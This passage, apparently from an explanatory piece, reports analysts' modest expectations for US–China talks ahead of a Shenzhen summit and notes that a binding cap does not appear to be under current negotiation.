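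Analysts who follow the US–China talks expect little progress soon. Before the Shenzhen summit, Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that she expected no major breakthrough, but that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Both were talking about one meeting, so their views are weak evidence about what might be possible in five years. They do suggest that people close to the subject don't see a binding cap as part of the current negotiations.
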